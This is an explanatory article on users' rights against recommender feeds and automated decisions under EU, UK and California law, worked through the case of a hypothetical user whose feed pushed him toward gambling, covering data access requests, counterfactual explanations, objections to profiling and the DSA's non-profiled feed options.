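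Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally denied shadowbanning, which means demoting content without telling the user. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning*, their denials typically relied on a definition from 2001. They attributed reported cases to technical glitches, chance or posts that were not engaging enough. But *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged reducing the visibility of what they call "borderline content". A platform could therefore deny shadowbanning under its own definition while doing much of what users were complaining about.

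In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) calls this kind of response "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a platform understands its own algorithm best, the platform can make users doubt what they know and can weaken credible criticism. *Platform gaslighting* extends the idea beyond shadowbanning, using interviews and public statements to describe cases in which Meta and TikTok contradicted both users' experiences and research evidence.

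"Gaslighting" implies an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish from outside. An employee who sends a standard denial may know no more about the ranking than the user does. Interviews with people who feel wronged also cannot show how often they are right. But a false denial is harmful whatever the motive, because a user who has noticed something real may stop trusting what they noticed.

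### Mistaken beliefs and delusions

Some beliefs about algorithms are wrong, usually for ordinary reasons such as coincidence, but a few are part of an illness. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 sources going back to 1810, when a doctor described a patient who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. Later patients had similar beliefs about radio, television and the internet, and some now have them about recommendation algorithms or chatbots.

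The largest recent study in the review covered 228 adults receiving treatment for psychosis in the US between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusional thoughts, 104 described delusions about technology, and the odds of describing such delusions rose by about 15% a year. These people were already in intensive treatment, so the figures can't be used to estimate how likely someone who complains about a feed is to be ill.

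Feeds infer people's interests from small details of their behavior, so the subject of a belief is not a reliable sign of illness. Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to look instead at how firmly the person holds the belief, how much it preoccupies and distresses them, and how it affects their life. Clinicians also need to understand the technology. Someone who says that watching betting clips brings more of them is right. Someone who thinks a hacker deleted their messages may have misread an automatic deletion setting, and a good explanation may be enough. If someone believes that the clips contain secret orders, and no evidence could change their mind, they may need medical help.

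Unfamiliarity with technology seems to contribute to technology-themed delusions. *Ever-present threats from information technology* notes that people in almost all the reported cases knew relatively little about technology. Teaching them how it works might help, although Bokhari and colleagues found no trials of this for such delusions. They do describe a case in which a patient and clinician used the internet together to test what the patient's belief predicted, and the results counted against the belief.

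A person who tests alone can end up reinforcing a false belief. The review lists repeated checking and seeking reassurance among the habits that can keep a delusion going, so it is a good idea to set an end date for the test, as Jonas's 28-day experiment does. Someone who keeps extending the test, or becomes frightened by what they find, should talk to a doctor or a person they trust before collecting more data.

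### Answering a complaint that nobody can confirm

Complaints staff cannot diagnose anyone from an email and should not try to. Bokhari and colleagues warn that clinicians who do not understand recommendation algorithms may treat a legitimate concern as illness or dismiss something that needs attention. Complaints staff could easily make the same mistakes.

The desk can check the facts available to it and be open about what it cannot check. It might tell Jonas that his account received 310 betting clips in October and 45 in July, that most of them followed similar clips he had watched to the end, and that the company does not know whether they affected his betting.

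The desk can also give him what he asks for without agreeing with his explanation. Turning off profiling or filtering out gambling content does little harm if he is mistaken, but the company could reasonably ask for proof before refunding his losses.

Software could produce most of this reply from viewing records the platform already keeps, so large platforms would not have to investigate every suspicion by hand. Staff could then focus on messages that need a person, such as those from users who seem frightened or at risk.

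If someone writes that the clips contain orders meant for them, the desk should not promise to remove the orders, since that would confirm the belief. It can explain in plain language why the clips appeared and offer the same settings it offers everyone else. If the person sounds distressed, the desk can also suggest where to find help, but it should answer the complaint whether or not they take up the suggestion.

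## Requesting personal data and an explanation of its use

Jonas has a legal right to much of the information he would like from a complaints desk. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it uses their personal data, what it does with the data and who else receives it, and can get a copy. The first copy is free. Jonas does not need a lawyer, a special form or a reason. He should send separate requests to the video platform and the bookmaker, because each is a controller for the data it holds.

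### What to ask for

Most large platforms have a download button, but a written request can cover more. Jonas could ask the platform for:

- a record of the videos and adverts it showed him, with dates and times;
- the interests and audience categories it has assigned to him, such as "football" or "gambling";
- the source of any data about him that it did not collect from him;
- the names of the companies that received his data;
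- the purposes it uses the data for, and how long it keeps them;
- whether it makes solely automated decisions about him and, if so, the logic behind them.

Interests that a company has inferred about a person are personal data, just as an email address is. Asking explicitly for the names of recipients is worthwhile. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who asks is entitled to the identities of the recipients. The company can give only the categories of recipient if it cannot identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The bookmaker's answer might reveal that it had uploaded Jonas's email address to the video platform to target him with adverts, which would connect two influences that he could not tell apart before.

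He should also ask the bookmaker for its record of the offers it sent him, the marketing group it put him in and any score it keeps for his risk of problem gambling. A record showing that the bookmaker's software flagged him as at risk in August, and that the offers continued until October, would be more useful to him than most of what the platform could supply.

### Deadlines and permitted refusals

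A controller must answer without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person within the first month and explain why. A company that receives Jonas's request on 3 November has until 3 December, or until 3 February if it has good grounds for an extension.

The company may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. Jonas can usually avoid this by sending the request while logged in to his account. The company may also withhold details that would expose other people's data or its trade secrets, but it cannot refuse the whole request on those grounds. If it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, it may charge a reasonable fee or decline to act. It must give reasons for any refusal and tell the person that they can complain to the data protection authority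 or go to court.

### What people get back

Companies have often failed to answer properly. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, sent requests to the vendors of 225 apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19 to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply, and only 15 to 53% fulfilled the request. Between 7 and 13% of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements. Compliance got worse between the GDPR's start in May 2018 and the end of the study. The figures are old and cover many small companies that handled requests by hand, so they are a poor guide to how the largest platforms would respond today.

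Large platforms mostly answer through automated tools, which makes a reply more likely, but the reply can be incomplete. The privacy group noyb tested eight streaming services, including Netflix, Spotify and YouTube, and filed complaints against all of them in January 2019. Two had not replied, and noyb found that none of the others had supplied everything the law requires. Users typically received raw data but not, for instance, the names of the companies that had received it. The sample was small and a campaign group chose it, but regulators later agreed with part of the criticism. Sweden's data protection authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor in 2023, and the Dutch authority fined Netflix €4.75 million in 2024, in both cases for not telling customers clearly enough how the company used their data.

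In July 2025 noyb also complained about TikTok, alleging that it had given a user only part of his data, in a form that was hard to understand. Jonas can use the start times in his TikTok viewing history to estimate how long he stayed on a clip. If one began at 21:04:10 and the next at 21:04:52, he spent at most 42 seconds on the first. But the history doesn't include the scores TikTok used to choose those clips, or the clips that scored slightly too low to be shown.

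People can request data that a platform's download tool leaves out. The EDPB's guidelines on the right of access accept such tools as a convenient way to answer requests, provided that people can still get the rest of their data. Jonas should therefore download his file first and then write to the platform listing what is missing, because a specific list is harder to answer with a link to the same file.

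### The refused phone contract

In the leading case on explanations, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as too weak. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her any more.

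According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had given CK a score and stated that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the authority responsible, to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had provided no further information since the ruling.

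CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency should also, in the expert's view, give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosures. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had already received showed her to have very good credit, yet the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

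Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what that requires. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how, even if the system is complicated.

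The formula the expert wanted would have helped a statistician check the score, but CK needed an explanation she could use to contest the refusal. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They also held that the agency must explain why the score it gave her differed from the result of the actual profiling, if the Austrian court confirmed that it did.

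A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot fix the result in advance, as Austria had with a law that generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret. The procedure prevents a company from deciding alone what stays secret, but CK may still have to trust someone else's reading of material she never sees. It is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of October 2019 and the EU ruling, after which the case went back to Vienna for a decision on what the agency had to disclose.

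### Counterfactual explanations

Telling people how a change in their data would have altered the result is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation: the smallest change in the input that would change the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model. They find the change by solving:

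min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is zero when the altered data produce the wanted output. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and in practice the method raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The method then searches for the altered version closest to the real data among those that work.

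Suppose a phone company accepts customers with at least 56 points, and calculates the score like this:

score = 50 + 3 × (years at current address) − 9 × (missed payments)

An applicant with two years at her address and one missed payment scores 47. She would reach 56 with five years at the address, or with no missed payment. To compare years with payments, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people. If the typical variation is six years at an address and one missed payment, the distances are 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1. The longer stay is the nearer alternative, so the company would tell her, "If you had lived at your address for five years instead of two, we would have accepted you."

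She can understand this sentence without knowing the formula, but it leaves out the missed payment. If that record is a mistake, she misses her best ground for contesting the refusal. If the typical variation were two years instead of six, the longer stay would have a distance of 1.5, and the explanation would mention the payment instead. The choice of distance measure can therefore determine what a customer learns. A company should give several counterfactuals, and a customer should also ask for the underlying data so that she can spot errors the explanation omits.

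### Why a feed is harder to explain

An application for a loan or a phone contract has one result, and everyone agrees on the alternative. If Jonas watches 200 clips an evening on 25 evenings a month, his feed produces 5,000 results a month, each with its own counterfactual. The explanation for one of them could be quite simple. In the earlier example, a betting clip scored 1.00 and beat a cooking clip with 0.85 because the system estimated a 0.70 probability that Jonas would watch the betting clip to the end. If that estimate had been 0.54, the cooking clip would have come first.

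But 0.54 is an estimate based on Jonas's past viewing and that of other users, not a value he could have entered on a form. To turn it into a useful explanation, the platform would have to work out what he could have done differently, such as skipping four betting clips the previous week. Many sets of actions might have the same effect. Removing one betting clip might also let the next one in, since candidate clips compete with each other and new ones arrive all the time.

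The inputs also depend on earlier outputs. If Jonas had skipped those four clips, the feed would have shown him something else, he would have reacted to it, and the platform would have had different data about him by the next evening. In the phone example, the number of missed payments can change without affecting the years at the address. But a change to one evening in a feed can alter every evening after it, so it is hard even to define the smallest change to the input.

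A platform could explain the pattern instead of each clip. It might tell Jonas, "If we had ignored the betting clips you watched to the end in September, your October feed would have contained about 120 betting clips instead of 310." To estimate this, it would have to rerun the ranking without those signals and assume how he would have reacted to the replacement clips. The researchers who copied TikTok accounts made a similar comparison from outside, so the idea is plausible. The estimate would cover only what the feed showed him, not whether he would have bet less.

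A request for an explanation faces a legal obstacle before a technical one. Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions under Article 22, which are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal of CK's contract was treated as such a decision throughout the case, and the ruling covers only decisions of that kind. A platform will argue that putting a betting clip in a feed is not such a decision, and for a single clip it is probably right. The article requires an explanation "at least in those cases", which leaves room for others, but the judgment does not establish in which other cases a company must give one.

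The rest of Article 15 has no such limit. The Court of Justice distinguished the explanation from access to the data themselves, which comes under the article's opening words. It held that CK could use the right of access to obtain the credit profile the agency had created. By the same reasoning, Jonas can obtain a label such as "likely gambler" without showing that anyone has made a decision about him, though he may not find out how the platform arrived at it.

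Some systems may have no such label. A recommender can represent a user as a list of several hundred numbers, none of which stands for gambling by itself. Jonas could do little with this list, and although the platform has to communicate intelligibly, it may say it has nothing clearer. He could then ask which topics it predicts he will watch most, which it can answer from its own predictions.

### When a company can call a request abusive

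Companies sometimes suspect that a person is requesting data mainly to find a violation they can sue over. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

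In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that even a first request for access to personal data can be excessive (*A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive*, 2026). The company must show that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. It can point to how soon the request followed the sign-up, why the person provided the data and whether they have made many similar claims. If a company unlawfully fails to answer a request, the person can receive compensation, including for loss of control over their data, but only if they prove actual damage and their own conduct was not its determining cause.

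The datenschutz-notizen commentary *When access requests become abusive* describes this threshold as strict and hard to meet in practice. Jonas should be safely below it because he has used both services for a long time and wants to know what they did with his data.

The Digital Omnibus could change the test. The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This could have been a problem for Jonas, who wants the data partly because he is worried about his gambling. The proposal would also have been hard to reconcile with a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a patient did not have to give reasons for requesting his medical records, even if he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

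The member states moved closer to the Court's approach. Under their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company would instead have to show an "abusive intention". An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), gives examples, including sending large numbers of near-identical requests solely to harm the company and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. It also says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

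Another of its examples, a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", is more worrying. Gathering evidence for a genuine claim should not count, but a bookmaker facing a lawsuit from Jonas could use the phrase to delay its answer. Until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a final text, the current GDPR and the Brillen Rottler ruling apply. Jonas can avoid most arguments about abuse by asking for specific data, keeping any demand for his losses out of the request, and especially by not offering to drop the request if the bookmaker pays him.

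## Objecting to profiling and demanding human review

Jonas's data requests may show him what the platform and the bookmaker hold about him, but they do not oblige either company to change anything. To seek changes, he can use two other articles of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company leaves entirely to software, and Article 21 lets people object to certain uses of their data. Article 21 is likely to help him more, although Article 22 sounds closer to his complaint.

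### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's introductory notes give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read the word "decision" broadly in SCHUFA (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would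 have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

A company cannot avoid the article's requirements by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers from the UK and Portugal against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that employees had reviewed these cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications the reviewers had.

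The same court held that the software Uber used to match drivers with passengers could also come under Article 22, because it influenced what drivers earned. It reached a similar conclusion about profiles that Ola used in allocating rides. These findings may matter more to Jonas than the ones about closed accounts. A single ride is worth only a few euros to a driver, just as a single clip makes little difference to a viewer, but the court considered the system's overall effect on drivers' income.

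The drivers won, but in October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not given two of them a proper explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### When companies may automate a decision anyway

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may leave a significant decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

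If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The person can also ask for the explanation that CK sought from the Austrian credit agency. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

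Suppose the bookmaker's software flags Jonas's card as possibly stolen and freezes his account with €600 in it. He can write to the bookmaker, identify the decision and its date, ask for a person to review it and attach a bank statement showing that the card is his. The bookmaker has the same deadline to reply as for a data request. The review is meaningful only if the reviewer looks at the statement and has the authority to release the money. If the reviewer can only repeat the software's decision to Jonas, the bookmaker has the same problem as Uber.

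### Whether a feed can be a decision

In its final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, dated 17 September 2026, the EDPB wrote that it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22, notably where the consequences can be serious. The guidelines steer national data protection authorities but do not bind courts. Jonas can use them to argue that Article 22 applies, but it is uncertain whether he would win.

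The EDPB (2025) gave its reasoning in its consultation draft. It relied on SCHUFA for the broad meaning of "decision" and noted that the effect on the person can be economic or social as well as legal. It gave recommendations of homes and jobs as examples. It judged whether an effect is significant by a test European regulators set out in 2018. Under this test, a decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behavior or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person or, at the extreme, to exclude or discriminate against them.

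Jonas cannot prove that the clips made him bet more, but the word "potential" means the test does not require proof that the harm has already happened. The test also explicitly mentions behavior and choices, which are what a feed affects.

Meta objected strongly to the draft. It argued that Article 22 is a narrow rule for matters such as credit, healthcare, jobs and education, and that ordinary recommendations fall far outside it. It pointed out that the regulators' earlier guidance places most content personalisation outside the article. Meta also read the SCHUFA ruling narrowly, as not covering preparatory analysis that no third party decisively relies on.

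Meta's reading of SCHUFA offers little help to a company that runs a feed. The third party mattered in that case because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. A platform calculates the ranking score and then shows the clip itself, with no step in between where a human could decide. Meta has a better argument about the size of the effect. The 2018 guidelines give credit, healthcare, jobs and education as examples. The list is not presented as complete, but showing someone a betting clip has a much smaller effect than refusing them a mortgage.

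Meta also cited its appeals processes as human oversight. But Article 22 provides for human intervention as a safeguard for people who have received an automated decision, so the chance to appeal does not make that decision a human one.

Meta also warned that the EDPB's approach would require human review of automated safety functions on an impossible scale, because large platforms make billions of moderation decisions. The EDPB partly accommodated this concern in the final version. According to its consultation report, the EDPB now recognises content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, for which the DSA provides suitable safeguards. Feeds differ from moderation because no law requires a platform to show Jonas betting clips.

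Other companies had similar worries. Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses, and many focused on Article 22. DOT Europe, an industry association, complained that the guidelines blurred the line between DSA and GDPR enforcement. Ecommerce Europe, which represents online sellers, commented on the same passage about recommender systems but shared the concern that these systems could significantly affect people.

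EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticised the draft from the opposite direction. Its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) accused the EDPB of repeating the industry's account of recommender systems as a useful way to find information. EDRi wanted the guidelines to acknowledge that platforms also use these systems to maximise screen time and push people into buying more. Although it did not directly argue that feeds are Article 22 decisions, it argued that human oversight must be effective and informed, which is impossible if a system's operators cannot understand how it works. That is a serious problem for anyone seeking human review of a feed, because the reviewer may have no better idea than Jonas why a particular clip came up.

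The final guidelines added that not all recommender systems pose risks. In the advertising section, the EDPB also added a footnote responding to criticism that it read Article 22 too broadly. But it kept the statement that a feed might qualify under that article.

### One clip or a whole month

Jonas's feed easily meets the requirement that software alone makes the decision, because nobody at the platform picks his clips. Whether the effect is significant depends largely on what counts as one decision. Suppose the feed led him to stake an extra €90 in October, when it showed him 310 betting clips. That averages about 29 cents per clip, which no court would call significant. The same effect every month would add €1,080 to his stakes in a year, which could be a lot of money for someone on a low income.

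The Amsterdam rulings on ride allocation support looking at the whole pattern, but the platform would certainly stress how Jonas differs from Uber's drivers. The drivers depended on the app for income and had to take the rides it offered or lose money. Jonas can put his phone down, and he has to open a different app and place a bet before he can lose anything. The Court of Justice has not ruled on an ordinary feed. The closest decision may be from 2024, when an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X's shadowban of Danny Mekić. His account had lost visibility, which is a more definite event than seeing too many betting clips.

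Even if Jonas wins, little might change. No reviewer could go through the 5,000 clips he watches in a month, but a reviewer could look at the monthly totals and delete an inferred interest in gambling. The platform could also ask for his explicit consent to the personalised feed, and he might tap "agree" to get back to his videos.

### When a targeted advert qualifies

Jonas has a stronger case against the betting adverts. The 2018 guidelines accept that most targeted adverts do not affect people significantly, such as a fashion advert aimed at women of a certain age in Brussels. But they warn that someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans may sign up and fall further into debt. The EDPB repeated the factors that regulators should consider:

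- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether companies track the person across websites and devices;
- what the person expects and wants;
- how the advert reaches them;
- whether the targeting uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

In separate 2021 guidelines on social media targeting, the EDPB applied these factors to a fictional user very like Jonas. Mr Leon follows sports results on his phone and computers and visits gambling sites. A social media platform tracks him across these devices and infers that he will be interested in betting. It also lets advertisers target people who are likely to be impulsive and have lower incomes, and a betting company uses this option. The EDPB concluded that showing him the adverts may come under Article 22 because they could seriously harm his finances, and would then require his explicit consent.

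Meta called this approach to advertising too broad and said it ignored the complexity of the systems and the high legal threshold. The example is only guidance, but it means a regulator could take up a complaint about betting adverts without inventing a new interpretation of the law.

The outcome would depend on how the bookmaker chose its audience. If it targeted all adult football fans in Jonas's country, Article 22 probably does not apply. If it uploaded a list of customers who had recently doubled their deposits, he has a much better case. His case would be stronger still if the bookmaker's software had flagged him as at risk in August and the bookmaker had then used that flag to choose whom to target. He can get some of this evidence with a data request, so it makes sense to send that first.

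### The right to object

Article 21 is simpler because no one has to show that a decision was made. It gives people a qualified right to object to profiling and an absolute right to object to direct marketing.

The qualified right applies when a company justifies its use of personal data by its own "legitimate interests", or by a task in the public interest. The person must give reasons relating to their particular situation. Jonas could write to the platform:

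"I object to your use of my viewing history to recommend gambling content. I have been betting more than I can afford, and these recommendations make it harder for me to stop."

The platform must then stop, unless it demonstrates that it has compelling grounds that override his interests or that it needs the data for legal claims. The 2018 guidelines give the example of profiling that benefits society as a whole, such as predicting the spread of a contagious disease. A platform would struggle to show that Jonas's extra viewing time is a comparable benefit. While the platform considers whose interests prevail, Jonas can ask it under Article 18 to restrict its use of the disputed data.

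Before writing, he should check the platform's privacy policy for the legal basis of the personalised feed. If it is consent, he can withdraw it. If the platform claims that it needs to profile him to fulfil its contract with him, the qualified right does not apply, and he would have to dispute that claim. He would have some support from the Court of Justice, which doubted in a 2023 case about Meta that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service.

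A person can object to direct marketing at any time without giving reasons, and the company cannot weigh its own interests against theirs. This right also covers profiling for marketing. If he writes to the bookmaker, "I object to the use of my personal data for direct marketing, including profiling," that should end both the emails and the scoring that determines which offers he gets. If he keeps a dated copy, an offer that arrives a month later would be easy evidence of a violation.

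The bookmaker may keep his betting records where the law requires it, and it needs to keep his email address on a list of people not to contact. His objection does not bind other bookmakers, so he has to write to each one. It also does not clearly cover the clips of people celebrating their winnings, since the platform may recommend those simply to keep him watching. He needs to use the qualified right to object to those clips.

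### O'Carroll v Meta

In 2017, Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner in the UK, noticed that Facebook was showing her adverts about babies and pregnancy before she had told many people that she was pregnant. She used her absolute right to object to Meta's use of her data for direct marketing, and when Meta did not stop, she sued in the High Court in 2022.

Meta argued that its adverts were not direct marketing, because advertisers chose audiences of at least 100 people and did not single out individuals. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, intervened in the case and disagreed. EU case law does not favour Meta's argument either. In a 2021 judgment on adverts in email inboxes, the Court of Justice considered it irrelevant whether an advertiser had picked out an individual recipient or reached people at random. The EDPB cites that judgment and takes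 the view that the right to object covers targeted adverts on platforms.

The case never came to trial because Meta agreed in March 2025, shortly before the hearing, to stop using O'Carroll's data to target adverts at her. She kept her account and could still see adverts that did not depend on her profile.

This is what Jonas wants from the platform's advertising, and it shows that Meta can switch off targeting for one person. But the settlement applied only to O'Carroll, and Meta did not accept her interpretation of the law. She also needed lawyers and more than two years of litigation to enforce a right that should take a single message to exercise. Later in 2025 Meta began offering UK users a paid version without adverts. This may suit people who dislike adverts, but it charges for something O'Carroll argued the law already gave her for free.

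Her case is weak evidence of how often such objections succeed. The GDPR does not require companies to publish how many they receive or accept, and those that succeed without a dispute rarely become public.

### Different rules in the UK and California

The UK has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, generally lets companies make significant decisions by software alone if they do not use sensitive data. A company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. If Jonas lived in the UK and his betting account were frozen, he could therefore still demand a human review, but he would lose the general protection against having software alone make the decision.

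The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the Amsterdam court's approach. It does not settle whether a feed can have a significant effect, but it lets ministers specify by regulation which decisions do or do not count. The government could therefore settle the question for all UK users, while EU users may have to take it to court. The UK has kept the right to object to direct marketing.

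California's rules are more precise and much narrower. They define significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Before using software to make such a decision without human involvement, a business must notify people and generally let them opt out, though in some cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

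The rules also specify what human review requires, which Article 22 does not. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. With this list, the Amsterdam court could have checked Uber's review point by point.

But the California rules explicitly exclude advertising, and feeds are not on the list of significant decisions. Earlier drafts covered profiling for behavioral advertising, but the state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025 after heavy opposition from business. If Jonas lived in California, he could opt out of the sale or sharing of his data for adverts that follow him between companies, but he could not use the rules on automated decisions to challenge his feed. This is clear from the text of the rules, whereas under the EU's version he has an argument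 that may or may not succeed.

### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would change Article 22 as well as the rules on data requests. The European Commission's original proposal replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which companies may make one. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the one for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision.

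A customer can currently argue that automating a decision is not necessary for a contract if an employee could make the decision just as well. Under the proposal, a bookmaker that automatically closes accounts would no longer have to answer that argument, but it would still have to let customers contest the closure and have a person review it.

The May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU again described Article 22, in its explanatory text, as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but kept the easier exception for contracts. It also stated that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

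Workers could lose more from these changes than people who watch videos, because more of the decisions about them clearly meet the threshold. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. For Jonas, the changes would matter mainly if a court first held that his feed counts as a decision. The platform could then try to rely on the easier contract exception, but it would still have to show that the profiling was necessary for its service.

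The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the member states agreed theirs on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the Digital Omnibus on data protection and online privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* sorts by whether they would strengthen or weaken people's rights. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), so any letter Jonas sends this winter will come under the current Article 22.

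## Choosing a feed that is not based on profiling

On the largest platforms, Jonas can leave the personalised feed by changing a setting. He doesn't have to give a reason or wait for an answer, whereas objecting to profiling can start a long argument about whose interests should prevail. The DSA has required these platforms to offer the choice since 2023, but some have hidden the setting or switched users back to the personalised feed. A different feed also may not change how much he bets.

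### What platforms must offer

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide at least one option that is not based on profiling "for each of ...", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If separate systems order the main feed, the short-video section and the comments, each needs its own alternative. An app with 30 million monthly users in the EU is too small to be covered, so it can offer only a profiled feed.

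Article 27(3) covers access to feed options and also applies to smaller platforms, except micro and small enterprises. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose one and change it at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the content is ranked. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, observed in 2024 that platforms seemed to read this article as requiring access to existing options but not the creation of new ones. The wording partly supports this reading, since the duty begins "Where several options are available". Only users of the largest platforms can therefore count on having an alternative.

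Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call such interfaces dark patterns. The DSA's introductory notes, quoted in EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), cover designs that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a user does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The article also mentions repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made.

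None of these articles stops a platform from making the profiled feed the default, so people who never look for the setting stay on that feed. Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the DSA, wanted personalisation to be off unless users opted in, but that proposal failed, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021).

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, several duties that came with it, including the duty to offer an option not based on profiling (CURIA, 2025). The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

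The law requires only that the alternative feed not use profiling, so its content varies by platform. On Facebook and Instagram, it is a chronological feed of accounts the user follows. TikTok announced in 2023 that its alternative to the personalized main feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. That feed could still show Jonas betting clips during a football tournament, when they may be widely popular. A feed of accounts he follows would suit him better, if he follows no tipsters. Neither choice necessarily turns off targeted adverts, which usually have their own settings, and he can object to them separately.

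The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR add conditions that the articles do not spell out. Platforms should pause profiling while the non-profiled option is active, present both options equally, and avoid nudging users towards the profiled one. Meta objected to the draft, arguing that neither law requires equal presentation or bans profiling in the background. The EDPB kept both conditions in September 2026. According to the summary of the final version, platforms should also honour users' choices.

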